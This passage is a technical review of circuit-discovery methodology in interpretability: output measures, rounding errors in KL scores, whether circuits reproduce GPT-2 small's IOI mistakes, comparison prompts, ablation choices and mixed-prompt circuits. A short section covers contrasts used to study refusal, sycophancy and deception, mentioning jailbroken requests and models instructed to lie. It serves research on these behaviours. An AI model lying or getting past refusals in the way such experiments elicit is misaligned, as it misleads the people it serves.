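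They also reported a problem with finding the Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the score of the right name. With the logit difference, ACDC did not find these heads at any threshold. With KL it did, but only at a very low threshold and along with many heads that the 2022 study had not reported. At a higher threshold, KL gave a circuit of nine heads, all among the 26 from 2022 and none of them negative. So KL is better here in principle, but in practice a researcher has to accept many extra heads to find the negative ones.

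Conmy and colleagues also compared the measures by testing how well ACDC recovered circuits that people had already found by hand. Their score was the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is roughly the chance that the algorithm ranks a connection from the published circuit above one from outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is perfect. On IOI, the score was 0.87 with KL and 0.59 with the logit difference. On Greater-Than, it was 0.85 with KL and 0.46 with the probability difference. KL scored higher on both tasks even though the researchers who found these circuits had used the logit and probability differences. But Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the published circuits probably include some superfluous connections and lack some important ones, which limits what a high score can prove.

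They name one exception, the Docstring task, in which a small model reads the start of a Python function and its documentation and predicts which argument comes next. ACDC with KL found a circuit of 34 connections with an average logit difference of −1.7, meaning that it favored wrong arguments, while the full model, at 0.48, slightly favored the right one. ACDC with the logit difference found a circuit that scored 0.32, but that circuit had 98 connections, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The circuit that people had proposed by hand did about as badly as the KL circuit, at −1.6.

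Conmy and colleagues concluded that KL divergence was "the least flawed" measure and that more people should use it. A year later, Heimersheim and Nanda advised computing several measures, since this takes little extra work, but wrote that they trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

Their main reason is that the residual stream is a sum and the logits are a linear function of it, apart from a normalization step. A head that always lowers the repeated name's logit by 1 therefore adds 1 to the logit difference, whatever the other heads do, so its score reflects its own contribution. They also consider it an advantage that the logit difference is insensitive to components like A. GPT-2 small needs some machinery to determine that the next word should be a name at all, and a study of IOI is usually not about that machinery. KL still measures its effect, along with "lots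 of variation we may not care about".

One weakness of logit difference is that it can give a false positive when a researcher copies activations from the original prompt into a comparison run to see what restores the behavior. Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the comparison prompt, where the model favors the other name. A patch that breaks the model, so that all tokens become about equally likely, brings the logit difference to around 0, which looks like recovering half of the behavior.

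The two groups disagreed less than their conclusions suggest, because they had different uses in mind. Heimersheim and Nanda were mainly advising people who patch one component at a time and look at each result. Conmy and colleagues needed a metric that an algorithm could optimize over thousands of steps without supervision. An algorithm that maximizes a measure of only two tokens will exploit the fact that the measure ignores the rest of the output.

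The logit difference is still widely used. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* calls it the generally recommended choice, for much the same reasons Heimersheim and Nanda gave, and *CircuitKIT* uses it by default to search for circuits in its validation studies. *Beyond Patching* treats a variant as standard for IOI-style work. This variant subtracts the logit difference on the comparison prompt from the logit difference on the original, so a good circuit has to favor the right answer on the original prompt and the alternative on the comparison prompt. But even for IOI, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites 2025 experiments in which different combinations of measure and ablation method each found a different, incomplete subset of the known heads. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found that the measure influenced the resulting explanation more than any of six other analytic choices.

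### Rounding errors, infinities and small denominators

The debate of 2023 and 2024 was about what KL measures. In 2026, researchers found that the computer often gets the number itself wrong.

A KL divergence cannot be negative, yet users of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, had reported negative values since 2019. The usual advice was to replace them with zero. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) showed in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* that this leaves positive errors, which are harder to notice, in place. If two distributions differ by a small relative amount d, the KL divergence between them is usually about the size of d squared. The standard formulas compute it by adding and subtracting much larger numbers that nearly cancel. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, each of those numbers has a relative rounding error of up to about 0.00000006, so once the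 true divergence is that small, the result is mostly noise.

Rounding error affects circuit discovery. Researchers often score each connection by the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without it. Most connections hardly matter, so most scores are tiny. Yang and colleagues scored connections one at a time with a standard circuit library and counted a score as wrong if it was negative or off by more than 10%. In 32-bit arithmetic, 19% of the scores were wrong for IOI on GPT-2 small, 46% for Greater-Than on the same model and 59% for IOI on GPT-2 medium, the next size up. Thousands of scores were negative. The error rate for IOI was higher on the larger model because its typical score is smaller.

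The effect of this fault depends on which connections a study needs. The errors affect scores below about one millionth, and in 32-bit arithmetic the 1,000 highest-scoring connections were correct in every setting. ACDC's published IOI runs used thresholds of 0.0575 and 0.004, which are thousands of times higher than one millionth, so the fault probably did not distort them. It matters more for anyone who wants large circuits with many weak connections, and much more for anyone who uses 16-bit numbers to save memory. In one common 16-bit format, only 38% of the top 1,000 connections on GPT-2 medium were correct.

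Computing the KL divergence directly from the logits with a rearranged formula, instead of from rounded probabilities, avoids these errors. None of the 32-bit scores computed this way were wrong. The errors are a reason to distrust some published KL scores, but not to prefer the logit difference.

KL can also be infinite if q(t) is zero for a token to which the model gives a nonzero probability. In theory, softmax never gives exactly zero, but a computer rounds a small enough probability down to zero. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, had this problem with the small model Pythia-160M and reported only logit and probability differences in their main results. They add that their experiments with KL gave no qualitatively different results. Their conclusions are about how much circuits vary between samples and between wordings, and such broad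 conclusions can hold under a different measure even if the heads in each circuit change.

Wu and colleagues found a separate problem with faithfulness scores, which divide the circuit's effect by the model's. The model's effect on a single prompt can be close to zero, which can make the ratio extreme. Suppose, for illustration, that moving from the comparison prompt to the original changes the model's score by 0.05 and the circuit's by 0.55. The gap between the two effects is 0.5, and the faithfulness is 11. If the changes on another prompt are 5 and 4.5, the gap is still 0.5 but the faithfulness is 0.9. On one prompt in GPT-2 small, the faithfulness of a circuit of 31 connections differed from a perfect score by 0.27, and adding more connections raised the difference to around 80. Wu and colleagues traced such extremes mainly to the small denominator, and found that the gap itself tended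 to be larger on prompts where the model's effect was larger.

This makes faithfulness least informative on prompts where the model's output barely differs between the two versions. Averaging over many prompts hides this problem, but also hides what the circuit does on unusual prompts, including those the model gets wrong.

### Circuits that correct the model's mistakes

GPT-2 small is very good at IOI. When Zhang and colleagues (2026) had it choose between the two names in 100,000 generated sentences, it picked the wrong one 884 times. They examined whether the circuits that reproduce the model's correct answers also reproduce these errors.

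Correct agreement and error agreement compare only the choices that the model and the circuit make. Each one's choice is the answer with the highest logit among a fixed set of candidates, which for IOI are the two names. Correct agreement is the share of prompts the model gets right on which the circuit makes the same choice. Error agreement is the share of prompts the model gets wrong on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer. Nobody noticed a problem in the averages because the model makes so few errors. A circuit that always named the right person would agree with GPT-2 small on 99.1% of those sentences while reproducing none of its errors.

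Zhang and colleagues tested the 26 heads from 2022 and circuits from three automated methods: ACDC; EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate each connection's importance; and Edge Pruning, which learns a gate for each connection. All three methods used KL divergence to search for a circuit that matched the model's full output distribution, with no reward for the right answer. For the main comparison, the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average.

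| IOI circuit | Size | Faithfulness on logit difference | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 circuit | 26 heads | 0.96 | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.17 | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 1.49 | 11.4% |

All four circuits agreed with GPT-2 small on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of the prompts it got wrong. Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce about half of the errors, so all four did worse than chance. Because there are only two candidates, a circuit that doesn't reproduce an error gives the correct name, so the circuits corrected between 58% and 89% of GPT-2 small's mistakes.

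The 2022 circuit is the most striking case of measures disagreeing, because its faithfulness of 0.96 would normally count as excellent. Heimersheim and Nanda had expected the choice of measure to matter less once a researcher has a circuit and only wants to confirm it, since all measures should agree by then.

The automated circuits may reproduce few of the model's errors because errors are too rare to influence the search. The model made only 135 errors on the 13,000 IOI sentences used to find the circuits, so an average over prompts almost entirely reflects its successes. Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by rerunning ACDC with half of the total KL weight on the errors. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct choices. On a set like theirs, with 884 errors in 100,000, the new circuit would reproduce about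 245 more errors but miss about 7,600 more correct choices. Searching on 500 errors and 500 successes gave a similar tradeoff, with 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on correct choices.

The rarity of errors also doesn't explain a result from another task. Zhang and colleagues tested six more model-task combinations from the MIB benchmark, covering multiple-choice science questions and subtraction. On the harder science questions, Gemma-2 2B made errors on 38% of the prompts used in the circuit search. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct choices but only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

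A second possible explanation is that the errors are mostly near-ties. If the model only slightly prefers John to Mary, almost any disturbance will flip the choice, so the circuit's failure to reproduce it is weak evidence about mechanisms. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a correct prompt on which the model's top two candidates were about equally far apart. On the science questions, near-ties explained much of the difference. A circuit with 2% of the connections in Llama-3.1 8B agreed with 80.0% of the model's correct choices on the harder set and 54.9% of its errors, but with only 46.7% of the matched correct choices. For Gemma-2 2B on the easier set, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained after matching at several circuit sizes.

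On IOI, near-ties explain very little of the circuits' failure to reproduce the model's errors. Under average ablation, the 2022 circuit made the same choice as the full model on 94.9% of the matched correct choices and 14.8% of the matched errors. Random disturbance would flip close choices in both directions about equally often. These circuits almost always flip them toward the right name, so they must lack something that pushes the full model toward the wrong one.

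The EAP-IG circuit for Docstring, where the small model is wrong about a third of the time, was an exception. It reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct choices, so a search can find a circuit that reproduces both at similar rates. The ablation method also matters. When Zhang and colleagues ablated with activations from individual comparison prompts instead of averages, the EAP-IG circuit for IOI reproduced 51.4% of the errors. But a smaller gap between the two rates isn't always an improvement. Under the same change, the hand-made Docstring circuit's gap shrank from 41 points to 8, mainly because the share of correct choices it reproduced fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

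### What the missing heads do

Zhang and colleagues then searched for what the 2022 circuit lacks. They started from its 26 heads, each used at one place in the sentence, and considered 3,574 possible additions, each a head at a particular place. The search rewarded error agreement and penalized extra size and loss of correct agreement. It selected 63 additions, which made the circuit more than three times as large.

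On 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which GPT-2 small got wrong, the extension raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered correct agreement by 0.41 percentage points, to 98.9%. It matched the model on 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct choices. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Biasing the original circuit toward the repeated name, by enough to lower correct agreement equally, reproduced 20%. So the gain comes from these particular heads, and they carry information about which sentences the model will get wrong, beyond a general tilt toward wrong answers. In a further check on 5,200 sentences, correct agreement fell somewhat more, by 0.85 points.

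In one of the recovered mistakes, GPT-2 small completes "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney". Zhang and colleagues found two ways such errors arise.

The more common route involves the object being given. Some of the added heads carry information about it, which changes how the S-Inhibition Heads read the signal that a name has occurred twice. The Name Mover Heads then attend more to the repeated name and copy it. When Zhang and colleagues inserted only this changed inhibition signal into the original circuit, the circuit made the model's mistake on 120 of the 137 sentences. Feeding the added heads information from a version of the sentence with "snack" as the object restored the right name on 107 of the 137. Holding the S-Inhibition Heads fixed removed 68 of those corrections, so much of the object's influence passes through those heads.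 Why a bone has this effect remains unknown.

The other route starts in the first layer, where five heads alter how the model represents the right name. This makes the name harder for the Name Movers to retrieve and easier for the Negative Name Movers to suppress. This change alone produced the mistake on 35 of the 137 sentences.

The procedure that motivated the original study doesn't use the object. This omission barely weakens it as an explanation of how GPT-2 small gets the answer right, but it leaves out the object's effect on which name the model chooses in these sentences.

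### Succeeding at a task and responding to its prompts

These are two target behaviors that share a set of prompts. One is the ability to name the recipient, which GPT-2 small fails to show on the sentences it gets wrong. The other is whatever GPT-2 small does on these prompts, right or wrong. In Cummins's terms, they are different capacities, so a head can have a function relative to only one of them. The heads that respond to "bone" are part of the mechanism for the second behavior and at most interfere with the mechanism for the first.

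On Garson's view, the first description would be better if naming the recipient were a function of the model. The errors would then be breakdowns, with no separate mechanism behind them. But GPT-2 small's training only rewarded prediction, and the object of a sentence often helps to predict who receives it. Training may have favored the object's influence because it usually helps, in which case the occasional wrong name is a by-product of a working mechanism.

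The logit difference suits the first target, especially if researchers select circuits that score high on it. For the second, the IOI results show that KL isn't enough, even though it rewards a match with the model whether or not the model is right. A search that keeps only a small part of the model can't match it on everything, and when successes make up 99% of the average, failing to reproduce the errors can have little effect on the score. Choosing a measure for one prompt and deciding how to combine results across prompts are separate decisions, and the second gets much less attention.

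Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting correct agreement and error agreement separately, together with the number of errors. They treat error agreement as a necessary but not sufficient test, since it can rise without any change to the circuit. On the harder science questions, adding a fixed correction to each answer letter at the output raised a circuit's error agreement with Qwen-2.5 0.5B from 38.5% to 62.8%. The test also requires a model that makes mistakes, so they left out Greater-Than, where GPT-2 small's top answer is always right. For a task like that, only a measure based on more than the top answer can show whether a circuit explains the model or just the task.

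## The comparison prompt and the method of ablation

Patching explains a difference between two runs of a model, so the mechanism it finds leaves out whatever the two prompts have in common. For example, when researchers compare IOI sentences with three-name sentences, the mechanism leaves out the grammar they share.

Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome", to show that the choice of comparison prompt determines which parts of the model patching locates. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that represent the language. Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts that process the landmark. Patching between prompts that end in "the city of" and "the country of" locates the parts that determine which fact about the landmark the model retrieves.

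### Why this rather than that

The philosopher van Fraassen (1980) makes a similar point about everyday explanations in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, using the question of why Adam ate the apple. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the question is why he ate it rather than giving it back to Eve, but not if it is why he chose the apple over other fruit. On this view, a why-question comes with a set of alternatives, often unspoken, and an answer has to explain why the actual event happened instead of them.

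Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, suggests explaining why one thing happened rather than another by finding a cause that was present in one case and has no counterpart in the other. Untreated syphilis can lead to a disease called paresis. If only Smith had syphilis, that explains why Smith rather than Jones got paresis. If both men had syphilis, it is still a cause of Smith's paresis, but it doesn't explain why Jones didn't get paresis too. Similarly, a head that tracks the grammar of an IOI sentence helps to cause the answer "Mary", but it doesn't explain why the model answered differently on a comparison prompt with the same grammar.

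Lipton points out that a comparison holds fixed every similarity between the two cases, including those nobody has noticed. This helps circuit researchers, who don't have to list all the grammatical processing they want to ignore. But they can also unknowingly hold fixed part of what they meant to explain.

Answers to questions with different contrasts don't simply combine into a fuller answer either. In an example that van Fraassen takes from Norwood Russell Hanson, a city planner blames a fatal car crash on tall shrubs at the turning, while a carriage-builder blames the brakes. The planner holds the brakes fixed and varies the shrubs, and the carriage-builder does the reverse. Similarly, merging two circuits found with different comparison prompts doesn't necessarily give a better answer to either question.

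### Three comparison prompts for one sentence

Suppose the original prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the comparison prompt swaps the names throughout to give "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer changes from "Mary" to "John", so the comparison can reveal heads that carry the identity of a name. But both prompts repeat the second name mentioned, so it cannot reveal a head that registers only that a name has occurred twice, or only where it first occurred. That would hide part of what the Duplicate Token Heads do. Changing only the last name, to give "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", reveals the position information because the repeated name is now the first one, but it still hides the fact of repetition because both prompts repeat a name.

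A comparison prompt with three distinct names can also reveal the mechanism that detects a repeated name, because no name repeats in it. It still doesn't reveal the mechanisms that handle grammar or predict that a name comes next, because both prompts require them. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend making small changes during exploration, such as replacing only the second "John" with "Alice", because this narrows down what each component responds to. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend changing all the names, since the test has to vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

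Unrelated text, such as a passage from an encyclopedia, differs from the IOI sentence in almost every way. Using it as the comparison prompt excludes only what the model does on nearly any text, so ablation can now detect heads that track the IOI sentence's grammar or predict that a name comes next. But because so much differs between the prompts, an effect no longer shows what a head responds to. With any comparison prompt, the logit difference still misses heads that raise both names' scores equally.

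*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) shows how patching affects what the original and comparison prompts share. In one task, Gemma-2 2B is given examples of words paired with their capitalized forms and has to capitalize a new word. When the comparison prompts disrupted the pairing but kept capitalized words as the outputs, patching made the model give wrong answers that were still capitalized. When the comparison prompts also disrupted the type of output, the model produced other kinds of tokens.

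A comparison prompt can also change too little. *CircuitKIT* can generate prompts that add a distraction without changing the right answer, but it warns against using them to find circuits because they give the search nothing to trace. The two prompts also generally need the same number of tokens, so that each activation has a counterpart at the same position.

### What to put in place of an activation

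Suppose a head's output were a single number, which is 7 on the Mary and John sentence and averages 5 on three-name sentences from the same template. The difference of 2 comes from the repeated name. The invented figures below show how much each kind of ablation would change this output.

| Ablation | New value | Change | What the experiment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −7 | Whether the answer depends on the head having any output |
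| Mean over three-name sentences | 5 | −2 | Whether it depends on how this sentence differs from the average one |
| Resample from one three-name sentence | 4.6 | −2.4 | What happens if the head responds as it would to that sentence |
| Resample from the sentence with the names swapped | 7 | 0 | The same, but this head responds to both sentences alike |
| Optimal | 5.8, learned | −1.2 | How well the model can do if the head's output cannot depend on the prompt |

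Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation because it gave noisy results. The noise may arise because later components rely on a head's average output, so setting that output to zero could disrupt computations unrelated to repeated names. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, considers zero ablation generally unprincipled except for units that are normally at zero, such as sparse autoencoder features.

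Mean ablation keeps whatever is constant across the reference sentences and removes what varies. Resample ablation, another name for activation patching with a comparison prompt, also inserts information from that prompt. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a model has to name an athlete's sport from three options. Mean ablation of the whole model removes the information about the athlete, leaving accuracy at about 33%, which is chance. Resample ablation leaves accuracy at 0%, because the comparison athlete always plays a different sport and the inserted information therefore favors a wrong answer.

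*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that patching between paired prompts made good scores easier to get than mean ablation did, but gave less satisfactory circuits. Patching can miss a component whose activity varies from one pair to the next but not within a pair. For example, if an IOI sentence and its comparison prompt both mention a bone, patching leaves the information about the bone intact outside the circuit. Mean ablation over sentences with different objects removes it. GPT-2 small's mistakes often depend on the object, so this may be one reason the EAP-IG circuit in the last section reproduced more of them when the ablation used individual comparison prompts.

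*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes optimal ablation as replacing a component's activation with the constant that gives the model the lowest loss. Zero and the overall mean are also constants, so on the prompts used for fitting, the loss with the best constant is no higher than with either of them. Optimal ablation removes the component's information about the prompt while limiting the harm from an unsuitable replacement value.

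### Nodes, edges, noising and denoising

Node ablation changes a head's output for every later component, which tests whether anything relevant depends on that output. Edge ablation changes it for only one chosen component while the rest receive the original, so it tests whether that particular component depends on it. If head A affects the answer, it might act only through head B, or it might act directly while B reads A's output and amplifies it. Heimersheim and Nanda note that ordinary node patching gives the same result in both cases, whereas patching individual paths can distinguish them.

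Researchers can also patch in either direction. Noising replaces activations in a run on the original prompt with those from the comparison prompt, to test whether the replaced activations are necessary for the behavior. Denoising puts original activations into a run on the comparison prompt, to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behavior.

Noising and denoising can find different components. If the model needs both components A and B, noising either one breaks the behavior, but denoising only one does nothing because the other is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, denoising either one restores the behavior, but noising only one does nothing because the other compensates. The Backup Name Mover Heads are close to this second case, though such backups usually compensate only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate of about 70% compensation, so about 30% of the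 original head's effect remains visible.

Denoising can also make a circuit look smaller than it is. In one invented example, an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring only the neuron's output recovers the answer, because that output already includes the early head's contribution.

Mueller describes another way to miss a component. A hiker sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Likewise, a component can affect an intermediate signal even though the final answer doesn't depend on that component. A published circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia 70M contained a feature with no inputs, so it was unclear what produced it. Mueller repeated the search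 with that feature's activation as the output measure and found a chain that runs from detectors of individual numbers, through detectors of number lists and increasing sequences, to the feature.

### The published IOI circuit under other ablations

In 2024, Miller and colleagues identified six choices behind a faithfulness score: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes or edges, what value to insert, which token positions to ablate, whether to noise or denoise, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all the same choices.

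They then retested the 26-head IOI circuit without changing the model or the components in the circuit. Wang and colleagues had replaced the output of heads outside the circuit with averages, at specific token positions, and reported 87%. Miller and colleagues varied their method as follows:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Resample from three-name sentences instead of averaging over them | Lower, but not statistically significant for edges |
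| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Substantially higher |

Some methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating edges at the specified token positions gave a median well over 100%, even though this version best matches what Wang and colleagues had proposed. Scores also varied widely between sentences, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores were higher when the giver's name came first.

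These results show that the 87% figure depends on the test as well as the circuit, but not that the 26 heads are the wrong ones. To test whether the method of ablation can change which components belong in a circuit, Miller and colleagues used models built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a tiny transformer, so that the algorithm is known in advance.

One such model takes a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are x's. One of its edges carries information that the model uses only to distinguish positions. The edge is needed under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under resampling from another string, which preserves it because positions are the same for every string. Miller and colleagues conclude that researchers have to decide whether working out the position is part of the task.

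This explained an apparent failure of automated search. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, as zero ablation requires, but had tested algorithms that use or approximate resampling. When Miller and colleagues compared the results with the circuit that resampling requires, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly. So an algorithm's result may differ from a published circuit only because the two rely on different methods of ablation.

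For indirect object identification (IOI), they suggest zero ablation to find the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation to find the one that determines which name it outputs. Finding the first mechanism also requires an output measure other than the logit difference.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have found even larger effects of the ablation method. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports a circuit containing 0.43% of a model's edges. Its faithfulness was 0.95 with purpose-built comparison prompts but low under zero and mean ablation. The paper suggests that zero and mean ablation often produce activations unlike any the model normally handles. Alternatively, the model may need computations that the original and comparison prompts share. The low scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

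*Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models so that a behavior depends on fewer edges, found its circuits by resampling. Under mean ablation, Docstring circuits of 64 edges in Gemma-3-1B and 512 edges in Llama-3.2-3B scored zero, but a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Sensitivity to the ablation method seemed to increase with the share of the model ablated, so very small circuits may depend on it most. The paper explicitly does not claim that its circuits work when all other activity is zero.

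The choice of comparison prompt or ablation method doesn't always change which mechanism interpretability finds. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model continues a pattern of sums whose answers are all one too high. Ablating a set of attention heads made it return to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value chosen for each prompt. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four kinds of altered input for a protein model that recognizes repeated sequences. The choice of input affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism, and the circuits from one kind of input were largely contained in those from the others.

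When identifying backup heads, which other heads are already ablated matters more than the value that replaces an activation. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how likely they were to be backups on IOI. Ablating heads one at a time gave AUROC scores from 0.60, when activations were replaced with zeros, to 0.75, when they were replaced with averages. A ranking that accounted for other ablated heads scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with every replacement value tested. Erramilli (2026) similarly found in *Mechanistic Tomography* that adding a term for the interaction between Name Mover and Negative Name Mover Heads improved predictions of the effect of several interventions on IOI.

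### Contrasts for refusal, sycophancy and deception

*CircuitSteer* (2026) varied the comparison prompts for two unwanted behaviors in Gemma-2-2B while keeping the target prompts fixed. For toxic text, replacing the usual comparison prompts with general web text changed the circuit almost completely. The old and new circuits had a Jaccard overlap of 0.07 (the edges they share divided by all the edges in either). The steering vectors still pointed in broadly similar directions and had similar effects. For sycophancy, using unrelated text for comparison made the search fail. The target prompts were multiple-choice questions and the comparison text was not, so the method couldn't separate features of sycophancy from features of the format.

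Most studies of refusal and deception look for directions instead of circuits, but they depend on the contrast in much the same way, because subtracting one group's average activation from the other's cancels whatever the two groups share.

Harmful and harmless requests share the same chat format, so contrasting them largely cancels out the general processing of a request. The two groups still differ in harmfulness and in the model's usual response, and they may also differ in topic and vocabulary. The resulting direction might therefore represent the recognition of harm, the decision to refuse, or a mixture.

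A researcher can instead compare harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered. The two groups are roughly equally harmful, so the model's recognition of harm should mostly cancel out. But the refused requests may be more blatant, or the answered ones may contain a jailbreak. Sampling several replies to the same request removes those differences. It also makes the activations on the prompt identical, so any difference in activations can appear only after the model starts writing.

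To study deception, researchers can ask a model the same question twice, once with an instruction to lie and once with an instruction to be honest. Comparing the two cases cancels out what they share, including the need to follow an instruction and, if the model has to recall the right answer both times, that recall. The wording of the instruction and the truth of the answer still differ. Because the instruction tells the model whether to lie, this comparison cannot isolate how a model would decide to deceive someone without being told to.

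## The choice of prompts: one task, several circuits

To find a circuit, researchers usually write hundreds or thousands of prompts that they regard as examples of the behavior and search on all of them at once. Rai and colleagues point out that the standard search treats every prompt as an instance of the same computation without checking this.

The assumption enters through an average. For each prompt xᵢ, a method such as EAP-IG gives each connection e a score s(e, xᵢ), which estimates how much ablating that connection would change the output measure. It then averages over all n prompts:

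s(e) = (s(e, x₁) + … + s(e, xₙ)) / n

The circuit consists of the connections with the highest scores when averaged across prompts. Suppose half the prompts depend on connection A, which scores 10 on them and 0 on the rest, while the other half depend on connection B in the same way. Both average 5, so they rank above a connection that scores 3 on every prompt. A search that keeps two connections will return A and B as one circuit, although no prompt depends on both. A connection that scores 10 on only 5% of the prompts, and 0 on the rest, averages 0.5 and is left out.

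### One circuit for two tasks

To test whether this happens in practice, Rai and colleagues mixed tasks that have little in common. One was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". Another was entity binding, in which the prompt says what is in each box, such as medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name the object in one of them. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 600 prompts, either all from one task or half from each, and kept the top 5% of connections each time.

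| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each task's own circuit fails on the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's scores would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither.

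The three circuits are about the same size, so the mixed one contains only about 43% of the addition circuit's connections, yet it scores just as well on addition. Many of the connections in a circuit of this size are evidently unnecessary. Llama's graph has roughly a million connections, so a 5% circuit has about 50,000, which is more than enough to include two mechanisms.

The mixture doesn't have to be even. In GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit from a dataset of 30% IOI sentences and 70% repeated sequences of names scored 88% as high as a dedicated IOI circuit. The pattern held for all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG, but for only seven of nine with a cruder method, EAP. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding, so it had mostly captured addition. They therefore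 claim only that a search can merge two mechanisms in a way that faithfulness scores don't detect.

### Variants of one task

A researcher could easily mix two mechanisms by accident if they share a label. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks (IOI, entity binding, addition, and sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list). They compared variants that differed in one respect, such as the number of people in an IOI sentence, the phrasing of a sum, or the position of the box the prompt asks about.

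They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on 200 prompts from the other variant in the pair. A transfer failed if the borrowed circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than a threshold meant to account for chance variation in the test prompts. To set the threshold, they repeatedly drew two random resamples of a variant's test prompts and took the 95th percentile of the difference in score. The median threshold was 5.6 percentage points.

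| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplies 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. In sequence completion every pair transferred both ways.

Rai and colleagues base their argument mainly on the seven pairs that failed in both directions. Three of these compare different positions in a list of eight boxes, and all three involve the last position. Another three replace the names in IOI with letters, as in "Person X gave a drink to Person", and transfer failed in all three models. The last compares IOI sentences with three people to sentences with an extra clause. Some of the failures are large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the third box scored 0.39 on the eighth box, while the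 eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93. Others barely exceed the threshold for failure. The circuit for the eighth box fell 5.9 points short on the fourth, against a threshold of 5.3.

The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret because one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or the two may only partly overlap. The test also counts a transfer as successful even when the circuit overshoots. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on lists of eight passed on lists of two with a score of 1.98, nearly double the full model's effect. There would probably be fewer successful transfers if the test penalized overshooting.

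One IOI variant uses the passive, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John was given drink by". The answer is still "Mary", but Mary is now the giver and not the indirect object, so the task's label may not fit. Rai and colleagues still describe the variant as preserving the two roles. In Llama, the only pair of IOI variants whose circuits transferred both ways was this passive and the active sentences that put the answer first. These circuits seem to depend more on which name occurs once and where it stands than on who receives something.

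### Templates, name order and wording

Wu and colleagues looked for a separate circuit on each prompt instead of averaging across prompts. One of their tasks was subject-verb agreement, in which "The book on the table" takes a singular verb. They scored connections with a new method, CEAP. An earlier method, EAP-IG, multiplies an activation's total change between the comparison prompt and the original by an average gradient. CEAP instead weights the gradient at each step between the two prompts by how far the activation moved in that step. Circuits from different samples of one template were at least as similar under CEAP as under EAP-IG, so differences between templates are less likely to be noise.

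In GPT-2 small, the agreement templates fell into two groups. Circuits from the same group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Wu and colleagues also found that circuits differed between templates on two other tasks, IOI and Greater-Than, and in a second model, Pythia-160M.

They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. This would also make steering less reliable. In one example, they patched a circuit found on one prompt into the processing of another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favored singular ones. That is a single case, and their main comparisons concern scores and overlap.

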